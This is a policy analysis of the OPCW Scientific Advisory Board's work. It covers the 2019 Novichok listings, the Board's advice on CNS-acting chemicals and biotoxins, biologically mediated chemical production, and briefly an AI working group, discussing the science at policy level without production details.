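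Every change to the Annex on Chemicals follows the easier procedure. Only a member state can propose one, by sending the text and supporting information to the Director-General, who passes them to all members and the Council. Other member states and the Director-General may add information.

The Director-General then has 60 days from receiving the proposal to evaluate all its possible consequences for the Convention and its implementation. The Council examines the proposal, including whether it is a technical or administrative matter, and must send member states a recommendation with its reasons within 90 days. The recommendation, whether for adoption or rejection, takes effect unless a member state objects within 90 days of receiving it.

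One objection therefore stops the automatic outcome and sends the proposal to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, which decides it as a matter of substance, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. A single government can delay a listing or have a rejection reconsidered, but it has no veto. An approved change enters into force for all members 180 days after the Director-General notifies them, unless the Council recommends, or the Conference decides on, another period.

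The table shows how the two 2018 proposals went through these steps. The dates come mainly from the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023), which reprints both of the Conference's decisions.

| Step | Time limit | Proposal by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands | Proposal by Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member state submits the text | None | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
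| The Director-General evaluates it | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| The Council makes a recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019, for adoption | 25 February 2019, not recommended for adoption |
| Any member state may object | 90 days from receiving the recommendation | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| The Conference decides, if a state has objected | Next session | Adopted 27 November 2019 | Adopted 27 November 2019, after Russia modified it |
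| The change enters into force | 180 days from notification of approval | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The Council recommended adopting the joint proposal exactly 90 days after the three governments submitted it. The 90 days allowed for the Council's review include the 60 allowed for the Director-General's evaluation, so members had only a month to consider his evaluation. If nobody objects and every step takes all the time allowed, a change takes about a year from proposal to entry into force. Without Russia's objection, the joint proposal would have taken effect in about October 2019, roughly eight months earlier than it did.

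### Two proposals become a package

The joint proposal covered two families of chemicals. Russia's proposal followed six weeks later and overlapped with it. It had five parts: two single chemicals, one family, a pair of related families and a set of 14 individual chemicals. Russia was therefore objecting to one proposal to list Novichok agents while promoting another.

The Russian proposal failed in the Council because members could not agree on its fifth part. According to the OPCW, they disagreed over whether the chemicals in that part fitted the guidelines for Schedule 1. Those guidelines leave room for argument even when nobody disputes the data. The Council considered the five parts together, so the disagreement over one held up the other four.

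Burundi's objection prevented the Russian proposal from lapsing. Because Russia had objected to the joint proposal on the same day, the Conference would have to consider both in November, so the governments concerned had seven months to negotiate. Russia, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands consulted one another with the Secretariat's help, and on 24 September Russia submitted a modified proposal. The text the Conference later adopted contains four of the original five parts and omits the 14 individual chemicals.

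The Secretariat also had to help delegates understand the chemistry. The chemicals' full names are so complex that diplomats found diagrams more informative, and staff organised briefings on how to read the diagrams. When the Board discussed this in June 2019, members saw a great need to make chemical information easier for decision-makers to understand and suggested adding diagrams to the Annex.

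The Secretariat believed that none of the proposed chemicals had industrial or commercial uses and expected listing them to have little effect on declarations. The United States still asked companies in August 2019 how the additions would affect legitimate work in chemistry, biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. Industry would have more at stake in a proposal to list a chemical with a large market, which would probably meet more resistance at this stage.

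On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals. Its decision on the joint proposal refers to the poisonings in Salisbury and Amesbury but does not blame anyone. The decision on the Russian proposal refers to existing risks and threats without mentioning an incident. This wording let governments that disagreed about who had carried out the attack agree on what to list. According to China Daily, Fernando Arias, who had succeeded Üzümcü as Director-General, described the change as the first in the history of the Annex.

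Because the proposals overlapped, the two decisions added only four entries to Schedule 1. The entries came into force on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. For Canada, one of the three original proposers, its treaty series gives a later date of 5 February 2021, possibly because of steps required by domestic law.

### Where the Board fits in

Article XV does not mention the Board. A government does not have to consult it before proposing a change, and neither do the Director-General, the Council or the Conference when they consider the proposal. The Board may give advice, but somebody else usually decides whether it is needed.

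The Board gave its advice in July 2018, in answer to a general question about new nerve agents, before any government had made a proposal. It held no regular session between March 2018 and June 2019. During that period the governments submitted their proposals, the Director-General evaluated them and the Council made its recommendations. The Board received an update at its June 2019 session. Neither of the Conference's decisions mentions the Board's advice, although both cite the Director-General's evaluations.

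By June 2019 several governments had suggested that the Board review both proposals and help develop a compromise. Syria had made this suggestion in writing in April. The Secretariat replied in May that only member states could make proposals under Article XV. That is correct, but a member state could still have turned the Board's advice into a proposal, and the Director-General could have asked for that advice himself.

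The disagreement over Russia's fifth group was well suited to the Board because governments were arguing about whether particular chemicals met the guidelines for Schedule 1, which is largely a scientific question. The Board could have given them a common account of the evidence, or at least shown how little there was.

There were also reasons to keep the Board out of the decision. The main parties were already disputing who had carried out the Salisbury attack. Choosing between their proposals would have drawn the scientists into that dispute and put members from the countries concerned under pressure. The Board works by consensus, so it might also have been unable to agree. Only governments can propose changes to the schedules, so they could negotiate a compromise directly, and they eventually did.

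The deadlines are another obstacle, though not a decisive one. In 2018 the Board took 64 days to answer an urgent question. That is longer than the Director-General's deadline for evaluating a proposal but shorter than the Council's deadline for making its recommendation. If the Director-General had sent each proposal to a similar group on the day it arrived, the Council could have had the Board's advice in time.

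### What listing did not solve

Listing brought the chemicals under the Schedule 1 rules on production and transfers and ended the argument over whether they belonged on the schedules. But inspectors still have to learn elsewhere how to detect a chemical, and doctors how to treat the people it poisons.

The Board's 2023 report, which the OPCW published almost three years after the new entries took effect, contrasted the wealth of information on technologies such as artificial intelligence with how little was available on these chemicals. The gaps were limiting the work of both the Secretariat and the designated laboratories. The Board asked governments for six kinds of information:

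- data for identifying the chemicals, their precursors and their breakdown products;
- physical and chemical properties, toxicity and other hazards;
- how the chemicals break down, which affects storage and forensic work;
- biomarkers, the traces that exposure leaves in people and plants;
- how well protective equipment and decontamination methods work;
- suitable medical treatment.

The Board had already asked for much of this in July 2018, when it wanted reference data, medical treatments and better protection for inspectors, and urged governments to share what they knew. The Conference changed the schedules in the meantime, but the change did not oblige any state to hand over research results. The states most likely to have useful data are those whose defence laboratories have studied the agents, and they may consider the data secret.

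The gaps affect some countries more than others. A government with a large defence research programme can study a new agent itself, but most member states depend on the OPCW and its partner laboratories. If one of those states were attacked, its hospitals and emergency services would need information that other governments may already have. The Board therefore asked for medical information that the Secretariat could both share with member states and use to protect its own staff, and it encouraged the Secretariat to organise workshops on all six subjects.

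Some researchers have tried to fill the gaps with computer models, which cannot replace measurements. In June 2019, Board members discussing such studies recommended first testing the methods on known agents, for which experimental data exist.

### How much to publish

A schedule entry has to identify a chemical clearly enough for firms, customs officers and laboratories to know whether it applies. Listing an obscure agent therefore publicly confirms that governments consider it a serious weapon. This matters more for the Novichok agents than it would have for sarin, which was already widely known. The open literature on them was unreliable. The Board noted in 2019 that new papers on their possible structures generally lacked experimental results, and that some of their conclusions did not fit what was known about the Salisbury agent. A government or terrorist group relying on such papers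 might have pursued the wrong chemical, and an official list makes that mistake less likely.

This risk was probably worth taking. The general claims had been public for years, and a state capable of making a nerve agent would have other ways to learn about these agents. Identifying an agent is only a small part of making a weapon, and the schedule entries do not help much with the rest. Without the entries, states would have had no specific duty to declare the chemicals or restrict their transfer, and suspicious work would have been easier to explain away.

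How governments define an entry also affects how much it reveals. An entry for a whole family of chemicals covers close variants, so a developer cannot escape the schedules by making a small change to a molecule. It also reveals less about which variants military scientists preferred. However, a family can include so many chemicals that no laboratory can hold reference data on all of them. An entry for a single chemical is easier for laboratories and customs officers to apply, but it is easier to evade and identifies the exact chemical of concern. The 2019 decisions contain entries of both kinds.

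Whether to list precursors is a harder choice. In 2018 the Board asked for consideration of schedule changes covering both the agents and their precursors. The Conference later added chemicals only to Part A of Schedule 1, which lists toxic chemicals, and not to Part B, which lists precursors. Listing precursors could help authorities notice a weapons programme before anyone had made a finished agent, but would-be producers would also learn from the list which ingredients to buy. In its 2023 report, the Board suggested collecting analytical data on the precursors for the OPCW's databases. This would help laboratories recognise them without creating new trade rules, but it would not alert customs officers or suppliers.

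Governments can publish some kinds of information about a new agent and restrict others. Doctors need public guidance on symptoms and treatment, because nobody can predict which hospital will receive the first patients. British health authorities published a briefing for emergency departments in July 2018, and the US health department published guidance in January 2019. Designated laboratories need reference data, which states can send to the OPCW under restricted access. Production details are the most useful to a proliferator and the least necessary for detection or medical care, so there is little reason to publish them.

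The Board has moved towards wider sharing of the data it wants. In 2018 it asked governments to send information to the Secretariat in a way that limited the risk of proliferation. In 2023 it also invited them to publish in peer-reviewed journals, which would reach far more hospitals and laboratories. Publication also lets other scientists check the results, which matters because many existing papers are unreliable. But a government cannot take back a paper once others have read it. When it is unclear how data would affect proliferation, the safer course would be to share them first with the Secretariat and designated laboratories and decide later whether to publish more widely. In June 2019 the Board supported a Secretariat proposal for a scientific repository that could have both restricted and open collections, although it was meant for non-confidential material. A similar arrangement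 for sensitive data would need stricter controls that the governments holding the data trust.

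## Chemicals the Board warned about that remain unlisted

No government proposed listing the Novichok agents until after the Salisbury attack. The Board has also warned for years about biotoxins and about CNS-acting chemicals, which include fentanyl and similar drugs, but governments have listed very few of these chemicals. Ricin and saxitoxin are the only biotoxins on the schedules. Member states have instead agreed on how to interpret the Convention for CNS-acting chemicals, and they have been strengthening laboratories in response to the warnings about biotoxins.

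### Drugs that act on the brain

Doctors use fentanyl and related drugs to relieve severe pain and to anaesthetise patients for surgery. Police and military planners have been interested in the same effects because a chemical that made people pass out might end a siege without a gunfight. Russian special forces tried this in October 2002 by releasing a fentanyl-type chemical into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 of the hostages died.

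The Board's main objection is that the dose cannot be controlled. An anaesthetist measures the drug and keeps the patient breathing, but people who inhale it from the air take in different amounts depending on where they are, how long they stay and how fast they breathe. The chemical would therefore need a wide margin between the dose that disables and the dose that kills. In its 2023 report, published before the Fifth Review Conference, the Board stated that nobody had identified a CNS-acting chemical with enough of a margin for riot control or law enforcement. It had raised the risks many times before, and it considered some of these chemicals as lethal as nerve agents.

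The legal dispute is over the Convention's permission to use toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". On one reading, "including" means that police may also use toxic chemicals other than riot control agents. On a stricter reading, police may use only riot control agents against people. The Board is clear that CNS-acting chemicals are not riot control agents, because the effects of riot control agents have to disappear soon after exposure ends. Their use therefore can't be defended as riot control, but the Board's scientific advice can't settle which reading of "including" is correct.

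In its report for the 2018 Review Conference, which the OPCW published that April, the Board called the technical discussions "exhausted" and saw no value in returning to the subject unless the facts changed. It regarded the issue as a matter of policy. Saying so was useful, because governments could otherwise have put off a decision by asking for more research. The Board still wanted the Secretariat to prepare for an attack, since the drugs were becoming easier to obtain. It recommended that the OPCW develop the ability to collect samples and identify these chemicals after an alleged use.

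Three years later, on 1 December 2021, the Conference of the States Parties adopted a decision on CNS-acting chemicals, by vote rather than by consensus. Delegations from 152 member states attended the meeting, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021). Under the decision, governments understand the aerosolised use of these chemicals to be inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. A police force that prepares such an aerosol for use against people can therefore no longer rely on the law enforcement exemption, and without a permitted purpose the chemical counts as a weapon.

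The decision added no chemicals to the schedules, so the companies that make these drugs have no new reporting duties. It also did not change the treaty's text, so a government that disagrees with the majority can still argue that the original wording allows more.

The Board noticed that the word "aerosolised" in the 2021 understanding does not cover gases or vapours, because an aerosol consists of small solid particles or liquid droplets suspended in a gas. Patients inhale some anaesthetics as vapours, and a police force that released one would not clearly breach the understanding. That would not make the operation lawful, but governments would return to their old argument about the word "including". The Board said the wording would need revision to cover every airborne form.

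In its 2021 decision, the Conference also asked the Director-General to have the Board continue reviewing developments in this area and update governments as appropriate. In 2023 the Board recommended that he consider a temporary working group on CNS-acting chemicals, with experts from bodies such as the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs. The group would have studied current developments, at a time when the pharmaceutical industry was adopting artificial intelligence and new ways to deliver drugs, rather than whether the known drugs were safe enough for police to use, which the Board had finished discussing in 2018.

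Fernando Arias, then Director-General, left the proposal out of his response. Sabrina Dallafior, who succeeded him in 2026, could still take it up.

### Biotoxins beyond ricin and saxitoxin

The two biotoxins on the schedules are ricin, a large protein from castor beans, and saxitoxin, a small molecule that some marine algae produce.

In 2018 the Board gave staphylococcal enterotoxin B, a bacterial poison, as an example of another toxin that weapons developers had already used. Its 2023 report mentions several more unlisted toxins, including tetrodotoxin (the pufferfish poison), Shiga toxin and a poison from the death-cap mushroom, as examples of what chemists can now make rather than as candidates for the schedules.

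The Board's 2018 advice on toxins was mainly about laboratories. It suggested that the Secretariat update its fact sheets on ricin and saxitoxin and write new ones on other toxins that had been weaponised or posed a high risk. The Secretariat could also choose a priority set of toxins for which laboratories should develop tests. This list would guide chemists without creating duties for companies or customs officers, and the Secretariat could revise it without following the formal procedure for changing the schedules.

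Many plants make highly toxic chemicals, such as potent drug ingredients and toxins for cosmetic treatments or cancer therapy, in amounts below the current reporting thresholds. The Board also wanted to examine whether the thresholds suited these plants. An amount that would be trivial for an ordinary industrial chemical may be dangerous for a toxin.

A temporary working group then studied how laboratories can detect and identify biotoxins, but it was not asked to decide which ones to list. Crister Åstot of the Swedish Defence Research Agency chaired the group, and the European Union provided funding. The group first met in person at its fifth meeting, in June 2022, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Sixth Session* (2022). It planned to write its final report after its sixth meeting that October.

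No single technique works for all biotoxins because they vary so much. Chemists can identify a small molecule such as saxitoxin with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that measures the masses of molecules and their fragments. For a large protein such as ricin, they may also need antibodies that bind to it or a functional test that shows whether it is still active. The Board reported in 2023 that relatively few laboratories were skilled in both types of analysis.

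The group concluded that the OPCW's designated laboratories should keep improving their analysis of ricin and saxitoxin. For other toxins, the Board proposed using outside laboratories, such as those on the roster of the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, through which the UN can investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks. This division is sensible because no laboratory can be an expert in every toxin. But the OPCW would then depend on laboratories outside its own testing system, so the Board also called for regular exercises.

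Several of the Board's 2023 recommendations concerned standards of proof:

- The Secretariat should define what laboratories have to show when they use antibody or functional tests, and update its criteria for mass spectrometry.
- The OPCW Laboratory should continue its practice exercises with ricin, saxitoxin and related compounds, and eventually introduce a formal proficiency test.
- The OPCW and the UN mechanism should consider a permanent working group to agree on common techniques and reporting rules.

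These technical details would matter after an attack, because a government accused of using a toxin would look for weaknesses in the analysis. It would find them more easily if two laboratories had applied different criteria, or if nobody had agreed on criteria beforehand.

Some chemicals are hard to prepare for because little has been published about them. In September 2022 the Board asked Åstot whether his group was considering bioregulators, which are substances the body uses to control its functions. He replied that it was, but that little information was publicly available. In 2011 the Board had the same difficulty with the Novichok agents.

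### The accusation about epibatidine

Epibatidine is a small molecule that scientists first found in the skin of an Ecuadorian frog. It acts on the nervous system, and drug researchers once studied it as a painkiller, but the harmful dose is too close to the effective one. It is therefore both a biotoxin and the kind of chemical that concerned the Board in its advice on drugs, but it is not on any schedule.

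The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny died in an Arctic prison colony in February 2024. In October 2026, Britain told the OPCW Executive Council that Russia had "highly likely" used epibatidine to poison him (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*). The same statement said without qualification that Russia had used Novichok agents in Salisbury and against Navalny in 2020, which suggests that Britain was less certain about epibatidine. The Kremlin has rejected accusations that the Russian state killed Navalny.

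On 3 July 2026 the European Union imposed sanctions on six Russians over the development of chemical weapons, including epibatidine, according to Інше ТВ's *ЄС продовжив санкційний механізм щодо застосування хімічної зброї до 2031 року* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. By October the sanctions covered 31 people and six organisations, whose assets in the EU are frozen. The EU extended the legal framework for these sanctions by five years, to October 2031, its longest extension so far.

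Neither the British accusation nor the EU sanctions depended on the schedules, because the general purpose criterion covers unlisted poisons. Listing epibatidine earlier probably would not have exposed a secret programme either. Killing one person takes very little of a potent toxin, and a government that made it for murder would not declare it.

An investigation would need a laboratory that could find the toxin in a sample and convince others of the result. In October 2026 Britain supported the Secretariat's draft decision to establish a network of laboratories for biotoxin analysis, but did not ask the Council to list epibatidine. Britain argued that the network would help the OPCW identify biotoxins quickly and trace those responsible.

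The Council met from 6 to 9 October and unanimously backed the decision to strengthen biotoxin analysis, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. The agreement was notable because governments were accusing one another of chemical attacks at the time. It came less than four years after the Board's 2023 recommendations, whereas the corresponding network for biomedical samples had taken about two decades.

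The network will need trained people as well as formal approval. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue *OPCW institutional documents* lists a 14 October 2026 invitation for African member states to apply for a 2027 research fellowship in biotoxin analysis. Such training matters because an attack could happen in a country whose laboratories have never tested for the toxin.

### Listing, interpreting or detecting

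Governments that are warned about an unlisted chemical can add it to the schedules, agree on how the treaty applies to it, prepare laboratories to identify it, or combine these measures.

Listing is the strongest measure against diversion because it brings declarations and transfer controls. It works best for a chemical with few legitimate uses that producers make in noticeable amounts. Fentanyl does not fit, because hospitals around the world need it. Listing the whole fentanyl family would cover several medicines, and the UN drug treaties already control many drugs in the family. However, Schedule 2 already includes BZ, an incapacitating agent with little civilian use that the United States once stockpiled. Governments could consider a similar entry for an individual fentanyl-type drug that has almost no medical market.

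The case for listing epibatidine is somewhat better, because it has no established medical use. Listing it would place research stocks under national control and make it harder for a government to explain away a secret supply. But researchers who use small amounts to study nerve receptors would face extra rules. The Board has already had to suggest easier transfers of small ricin samples, so governments would need to consider exemptions from the start. Listing toxins one at a time would also leave most of them unlisted, because there are so many.

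An agreed interpretation can cover a whole category of chemicals, including drugs that nobody has yet developed. The Conference can adopt one by vote without following the procedure for changing the schedules. This approach suited the dispute over CNS-acting chemicals because governments disagreed about whether the police could use them, and a list of names would not have settled that. But an interpretation does not require declarations or impose trade controls, and poor wording can leave gaps. An interpretation would add little for epibatidine, since no government claims a right to poison prisoners.

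Preparing laboratories helps with any chemical, listed or not, and the Secretariat can do much of the work without a new legal agreement. In 2026 the group that validates data for the OPCW's analytical database recommended adding more data from its working database. It also created three classes for unlisted chemicals that inspectors may need to recognise on site (OPCW, 2026). These cover relatives of lewisite, an arsenic-based blister agent, and relatives of chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3. None obviously fits fentanyl-type drugs or epibatidine.

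Laboratories mostly help after an attack, although the prospect of being identified may deter some attackers. They also rely on governments to share data. A positive test identifies the chemical but not necessarily the person who used it. For biotoxins, however, developing laboratory skills seems the best first step, because investigators would need them whether or not governments later listed a particular toxin.

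### Telling a scientific question from a political one

One way to tell whether a question is scientific is to ask whether new data could change the answer. If governments could accept the same data and still disagree, at least part of the dispute is political. The table applies this test to the cases above.

| Question | What could settle it | Type of question |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a fentanyl-type drug is lethal? | Medical and toxicological data | Scientific |
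| Does "aerosolised" cover vapours? | The technical meaning of the word | Scientific |
| Should the 2021 understanding also cover vapours? | A decision by governments | Political |
| May police use toxic chemicals other than riot control agents? | A decision by governments | Political |
| Did a sample contain epibatidine? | Laboratory tests that meet agreed criteria | Scientific |
| Does epibatidine belong in Schedule 1? | Data on its toxicity and uses, then a judgment about risk | Both |

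Some disputes are hard to classify because a single sentence can combine a finding with a judgment. When the Board said that no CNS-acting chemical had a "sufficient margin of safety", the size of the margin was a scientific matter, but deciding what was sufficient required a view on how many deaths would be acceptable in a police operation. Hardly anyone would object to the Board's judgment after the deaths in Moscow. If a chemist developed a drug with a much wider margin, the Board could measure the risk, but governments would still have to decide whether the police could use it.

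## Toxic chemicals made by biological means

Ricin, saxitoxin and epibatidine are natural products, but whether a chemical is natural or synthetic matters less than it once did. Microbes can make industrial chemicals, and chemists can make molecules that used to come only from organisms. Scientists call this merging of chemistry and biology convergence.

The convergence of chemistry and biology does not weaken the Convention's ban, because the definition of a toxic chemical covers any origin and any method of production. It does cause problems for the routine checks, which depend on lists of named chemicals and on declarations from chemical plants. In the late 1980s the treaty's negotiators were thinking mainly of the processes that weapons programmes had used to make nerve and blister agents, according to the OPCW working group report *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014). Industry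 was already making many chemicals with microbes and enzymes, so the treaty did not match industrial practice even at the start.

### What organisms and chemists can now make

Brewers use yeast to turn sugar into alcohol, and engineers now alter the genes of yeast and bacteria so that they produce other substances. The working group was most impressed by the example of the malaria drug artemisinin, which manufacturers made from a plant acid whose supply could not meet world demand. Researchers at the University of California transferred the relevant plant genes into yeast, which then produced the acid in high yields. The group thought this made it at least conceivable that someone could produce a toxin or another toxic chemical in a similar way.

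Some biological production methods need no living organism. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions inside cells, also work outside cells, and manufacturers use them in reactors to make drugs and bulk chemicals.

Chemists have meanwhile learned to make biological molecules without organisms. By 2014 drug companies considered chemical synthesis the cheapest way to produce many small peptides, which are short chains of the building blocks of proteins. Suppliers sold complete genes to order, and researchers had made a polio virus by chemical synthesis in 2002. Whole proteins were harder to make, and the group judged it impractical to make one the size of ricin by chemistry alone.

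A schedule entry covers a molecule, so it applies whether a plant, a microbe or a chemist made the molecule. Finding the producer is harder. Many fermentation processes start from sugar, which could hardly be put on a control list. An inspector can also infer less from a fermentation tank than from a specialised chemical reactor, because the tank's product depends on the microbe inside.

Quantity is also an unreliable guide to risk. The group thought that few people would use a new biological process to make large amounts of a weapon, because scaling it up took so much money and time. It made an exception for toxins that kill in microgram doses, because even a small process might yield enough. The treaty's reporting thresholds for unlisted chemicals, however, are in tonnes.

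### The working group of 2011 to 2013

In 2008 the Director-General told governments that convergence needed more study at a practical level. Many authors had written about what was possible in theory, but few about what anyone could realistically do. The Board considered the question in April 2011 and concluded that it needed help from the biotechnology industry. It recommended a temporary working group, which the Director-General set up that year.

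Ten of the group's fourteen members served on the Board for at least part of the time. The others came from DuPont, a London medical research institute, China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and the United Nations. Guest speakers included a scientist from the biotechnology company Amyris and a member of the Dutch community of amateur biologists. Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist, chaired the first meeting, and William Kane, a consultant to the chemical company Monsanto, took over when Mathews's term on the Board ended.

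The group met four times between November 2011 and November 2013. Governments could follow its work before the final report came out. For example, the Secretariat circulated the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Meeting* (2013) seven months before the Board's next session.

The Director-General had asked the group how far industry already used biological production, and whether anyone could use it to make toxic chemicals, toxins and bioregulators (substances that regulate processes in the body). He also asked about using chemistry to make biological agents, the benefits of convergence between chemistry and biology, the legal meaning of "production by synthesis", and cooperation with experts on biological weapons.

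The group cited a 2012 trade-press estimate that biological processes would account for about 10 percent of chemical production by 2020. A survey from the same year found that companies in ten countries were developing 68 products of synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms from standard genetic parts.

The group was less worried about weapons. It saw no advantage in making nerve or blister agents by biological means, and thought ordinary chemistry would be easier. It also saw no advantage at the time in using engineered organisms to obtain the two listed toxins. It thought some commentators might have overstated the danger of peptide bioregulators becoming a new kind of incapacitating weapon, because the body breaks natural peptides down quickly and absorbs most of them poorly. It rated the current threat from chemically made toxins and bioregulators as low.

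It also described benefits for defence. One engineered enzyme broke down the nerve agent cyclosarin 15,000 times more effectively than the natural enzyme, and biological sensors could help inspectors detect agents on site.

One of the Director-General's questions was whether experts could identify triggers or early-warning indicators of "game-changing events". The group discussed nanotechnology and other fields that were merging with chemistry, but it named no indicator. It came closest when it said that its view on toxins might need revising as the relevant technologies became cheaper, more efficient and more available. It gave no price or level of performance at which the Board should look again, so later members would have to notice the change for themselves.

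About half of the 19 recommendations are for the Board or the Secretariat to monitor or review a field, often before the next Review Conference. The group also wanted the Director-General to consider reviving it about every five years. In the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Twenty-First Session* (2014), he agreed with the report and set out a follow-up to each recommendation, including a possible new working group in 2016 or 2017. By 2023, no second group on convergence had met, and the Board had relied on its regular sessions and workshops instead.

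### Does yeast synthesise alcohol?

The legal question had the most direct consequences for governments. It depended on the meaning of three words in the Verification Annex, the part of the treaty with detailed rules for declarations and inspections. A member state must declare sites that "produced by synthesis" more than 200 tonnes of unlisted discrete organic chemicals in the previous year. It must also declare sites with a plant that made more than 30 tonnes of one such chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. A discrete organic chemical is almost any carbon compound that chemists can identify by name, so the rule covers many harmless products.

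In December 1997 the Conference decided that, for chemicals on the schedules, "production" included biochemical and biologically mediated processes. In November 1998 it referred the question about unlisted chemicals to the Board, where it remained pending for more than ten years, according to the OPCW's *Survey on Biomediated Processes* (2016). The working group answered that the term should cover "any process designed for the formation of a chemical substance". The Board endorsed this view in September 2012, while the group was still at work.

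Taken literally, the Board's definition would require governments to declare large breweries, because alcohol is a discrete organic chemical and about five million litres of ordinary beer contain 200 tonnes of it. The group suggested that there might be scientific grounds for exempting producers of alcoholic drinks and biofuels.

The Director-General referred the technical questions to the Board's working group on verification and planned to draft policy proposals after the group had reported and he had consulted industry. In 2015 the group recommended that states declare every plant that met the definition, however impure its product. It also advised the policy organs to exempt some plants and advised the Secretariat to focus inspections on the types of product most relevant to the treaty.

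Before asking governments for a decision, the Secretariat wanted to know how many plants it would affect. It held two technical meetings in 2016 with national experts and the chemical industry's international association, then sent a questionnaire to every member state. The OPCW's *Results of the Survey on Biomediated Processes* (2017) summarises the answers of 32 governments. Twelve already declared plants regardless of the process they used, four of them with exclusions. Seventeen did not, and three did not answer the question.

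Practice varied widely even among governments that gave the same answer. One state decided by customs code and excluded fermentation. Another did not count proteins as discrete organic chemicals but did count certain peptides. Some governments would have included the extraction of vegetable oil. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Fourth Session* (2016) records that the Board was uncomfortable with such definitions. Some states treated fermentation as biological but excluded fermentation with an added enzyme, although enzymes carry out the reactions in both. Others counted chemicals from natural sources, which raised the question of whether a genetically modified crop was natural.

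The survey also asked how many more sites governments would declare if they adopted the Board's definition. The table groups the answers by the intended use of the product.

| Use of the product | Additional sites |
|---|---|
| Food and drink | 2,904 |
| Biofuels | 182 |
| Alcohol for other purposes | 30 |
| Medicines | 23 |
| Other uses, including food additives and cosmetics | 11 |

If governments exempted food, drink and biofuels, the Board's definition would add only about 60 sites. This weakens the main practical objection to the definition, that inspectors would spend their time inspecting breweries.

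The figure of 60 is probably too low. Only about a sixth of the member states had replied, and nine of those could not give a precise number. China, India and Germany had not replied, and China accounted for roughly 40 percent of world chemical production. More replies arrived after the Secretariat published the results.

Governments also lacked a good answer to which plants were relevant. The convergence group had asked the Secretariat to study whether operators could convert a biological plant to make chemicals of concern. In 2016 the Board added that such a study should cover the overall capability to make toxic substances, not just scheduled ones. The OPCW regards plants that make different products in batches as more relevant than plants built for one product, because they are easier to convert. Many governments in the survey could not say which kind they had.

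The Secretariat presented the results at a workshop in Zagreb in October 2017. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board's Workshop on Trends in Chemical Production* (2017), the question had been on the Executive Council's agenda since 1997, and member states still had no common view. Participants wondered whether exemptions would complicate the rules, and noted that biotechnology companies worry about inspectors seeing their trade secrets. The Board thought it important that governments agree on a meaning, even if they decided to exclude biological processes.

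The case for the Board's definition with exemptions seems stronger. Without an agreed definition, identical plants in different countries can face different duties, and the OPCW cannot compare national declarations properly. The security gain would be modest, though, because a rule that starts at 30 or 200 tonnes will not cover a small facility making a potent toxin, whichever definition governments choose.

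### Toxins under two treaties

Toxins and bioregulators lie between ordinary poisons and living germs, so specialists sometimes call them mid-spectrum agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers them because they harm through their chemical action on the body. The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, bans toxins along with bacteria and viruses. The overlap between the treaties grows as chemistry and biology converge, because the same toxin might be extracted from a castor bean, produced by a modified microbe or made by chemical synthesis.

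Two treaties cover toxins, but the chemical schedules list only two toxins and the biological treaty has no inspectorate and no schedules, so nobody routinely verifies the rest. In 2008 the Director-General pointed out that the differences between the two systems raised legal issues. Tightening the rules on a toxin under one treaty would not change the other.

The biological treaty also has no counterpart to the Board. Its drafters created no organisation like the OPCW, and later protocol talks failed to add one, so the treaty has no director-general for scientists to advise and no article requiring anyone to appoint them. It has a small support unit within the United Nations, and member states hold meetings of experts, but these experts attend as part of national delegations. Governments and researchers have proposed an advisory body.

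For a few years the OPCW's working group filled part of this gap by giving experts on the two treaties a place to work together. Its members also took the subject to meetings on biological weapons in 2012 and 2013. Mogl, a member of the group and then head of chemistry at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, presented its early findings at a lunchtime event during one of these meetings (*On the Convergence of Chemistry and Biology*, 2013). Kane presented the final report to the biological weapons treaty's experts in August 2014.

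The group recommended keeping up these contacts. It suggested that the Director-General meet the chair of the biological treaty's meetings and ask governments to consider knowledge of biology when nominating Board members, and he accepted both ideas. In December 2017 the OPCW (2017) was still making the case at a meeting on the biological treaty, with slides on whether the chemical treaty was "A Convergent Convention?" Such events inform delegates, but they cannot replace a standing board because nobody has to respond to them.

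### The Spiez workshops and the later reviews

Scientists and officials concerned with both treaties also meet at Spiez CONVERGENCE, a series of workshops that the Swiss laboratory began in 2014. The workshops are less formal than a working group, since the Director-General does not set their questions and the participants do not have to agree on advice. This suits early discussion of techniques that may come to nothing. But they give governments no formal recommendations to accept or reject, whereas the Director-General answered the 2014 report point by point.

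The workshops influence the OPCW mainly through Board members who attend. They were on the Board's agenda in October 2016, and its 2023 report lists the 2018, 2021 and 2022 workshops among its sources.

The Board's October 2012 report listed the convergence of chemistry and biology first among the issues that might affect the scope of the treaty's implementation. At the Zagreb workshop five years later, participants observed that convergence went well beyond those two disciplines. The Board's 2018 report accordingly drew attention to particular techniques, such as genome editing.

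The assessment of toxins also changed. The 2014 working group called the chemical synthesis of most toxins a serious challenge. The 2017 workshop still considered producing large quantities for weapons impractical, but suggested a risk assessment of toxins and bioregulators. Participants also thought it might be worthwhile to review the schedules for any that proved dangerous. By 2023 the Board could name several unlisted toxins that chemists were able to make, but its recommendations on toxins dealt mostly with laboratory methods.

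## Assessing AI-enabled chemistry

The Board treated artificial intelligence (AI) much as it had treated biotechnology, first covering it in a broad survey and later assigning it to specialists. A temporary working group studied AI throughout 2025 and published its report in March 2026. The group found that chemists already use AI to plan how to make molecules, run laboratories and estimate toxicity. It made 16 recommendations but did not recommend that governments change the schedules.

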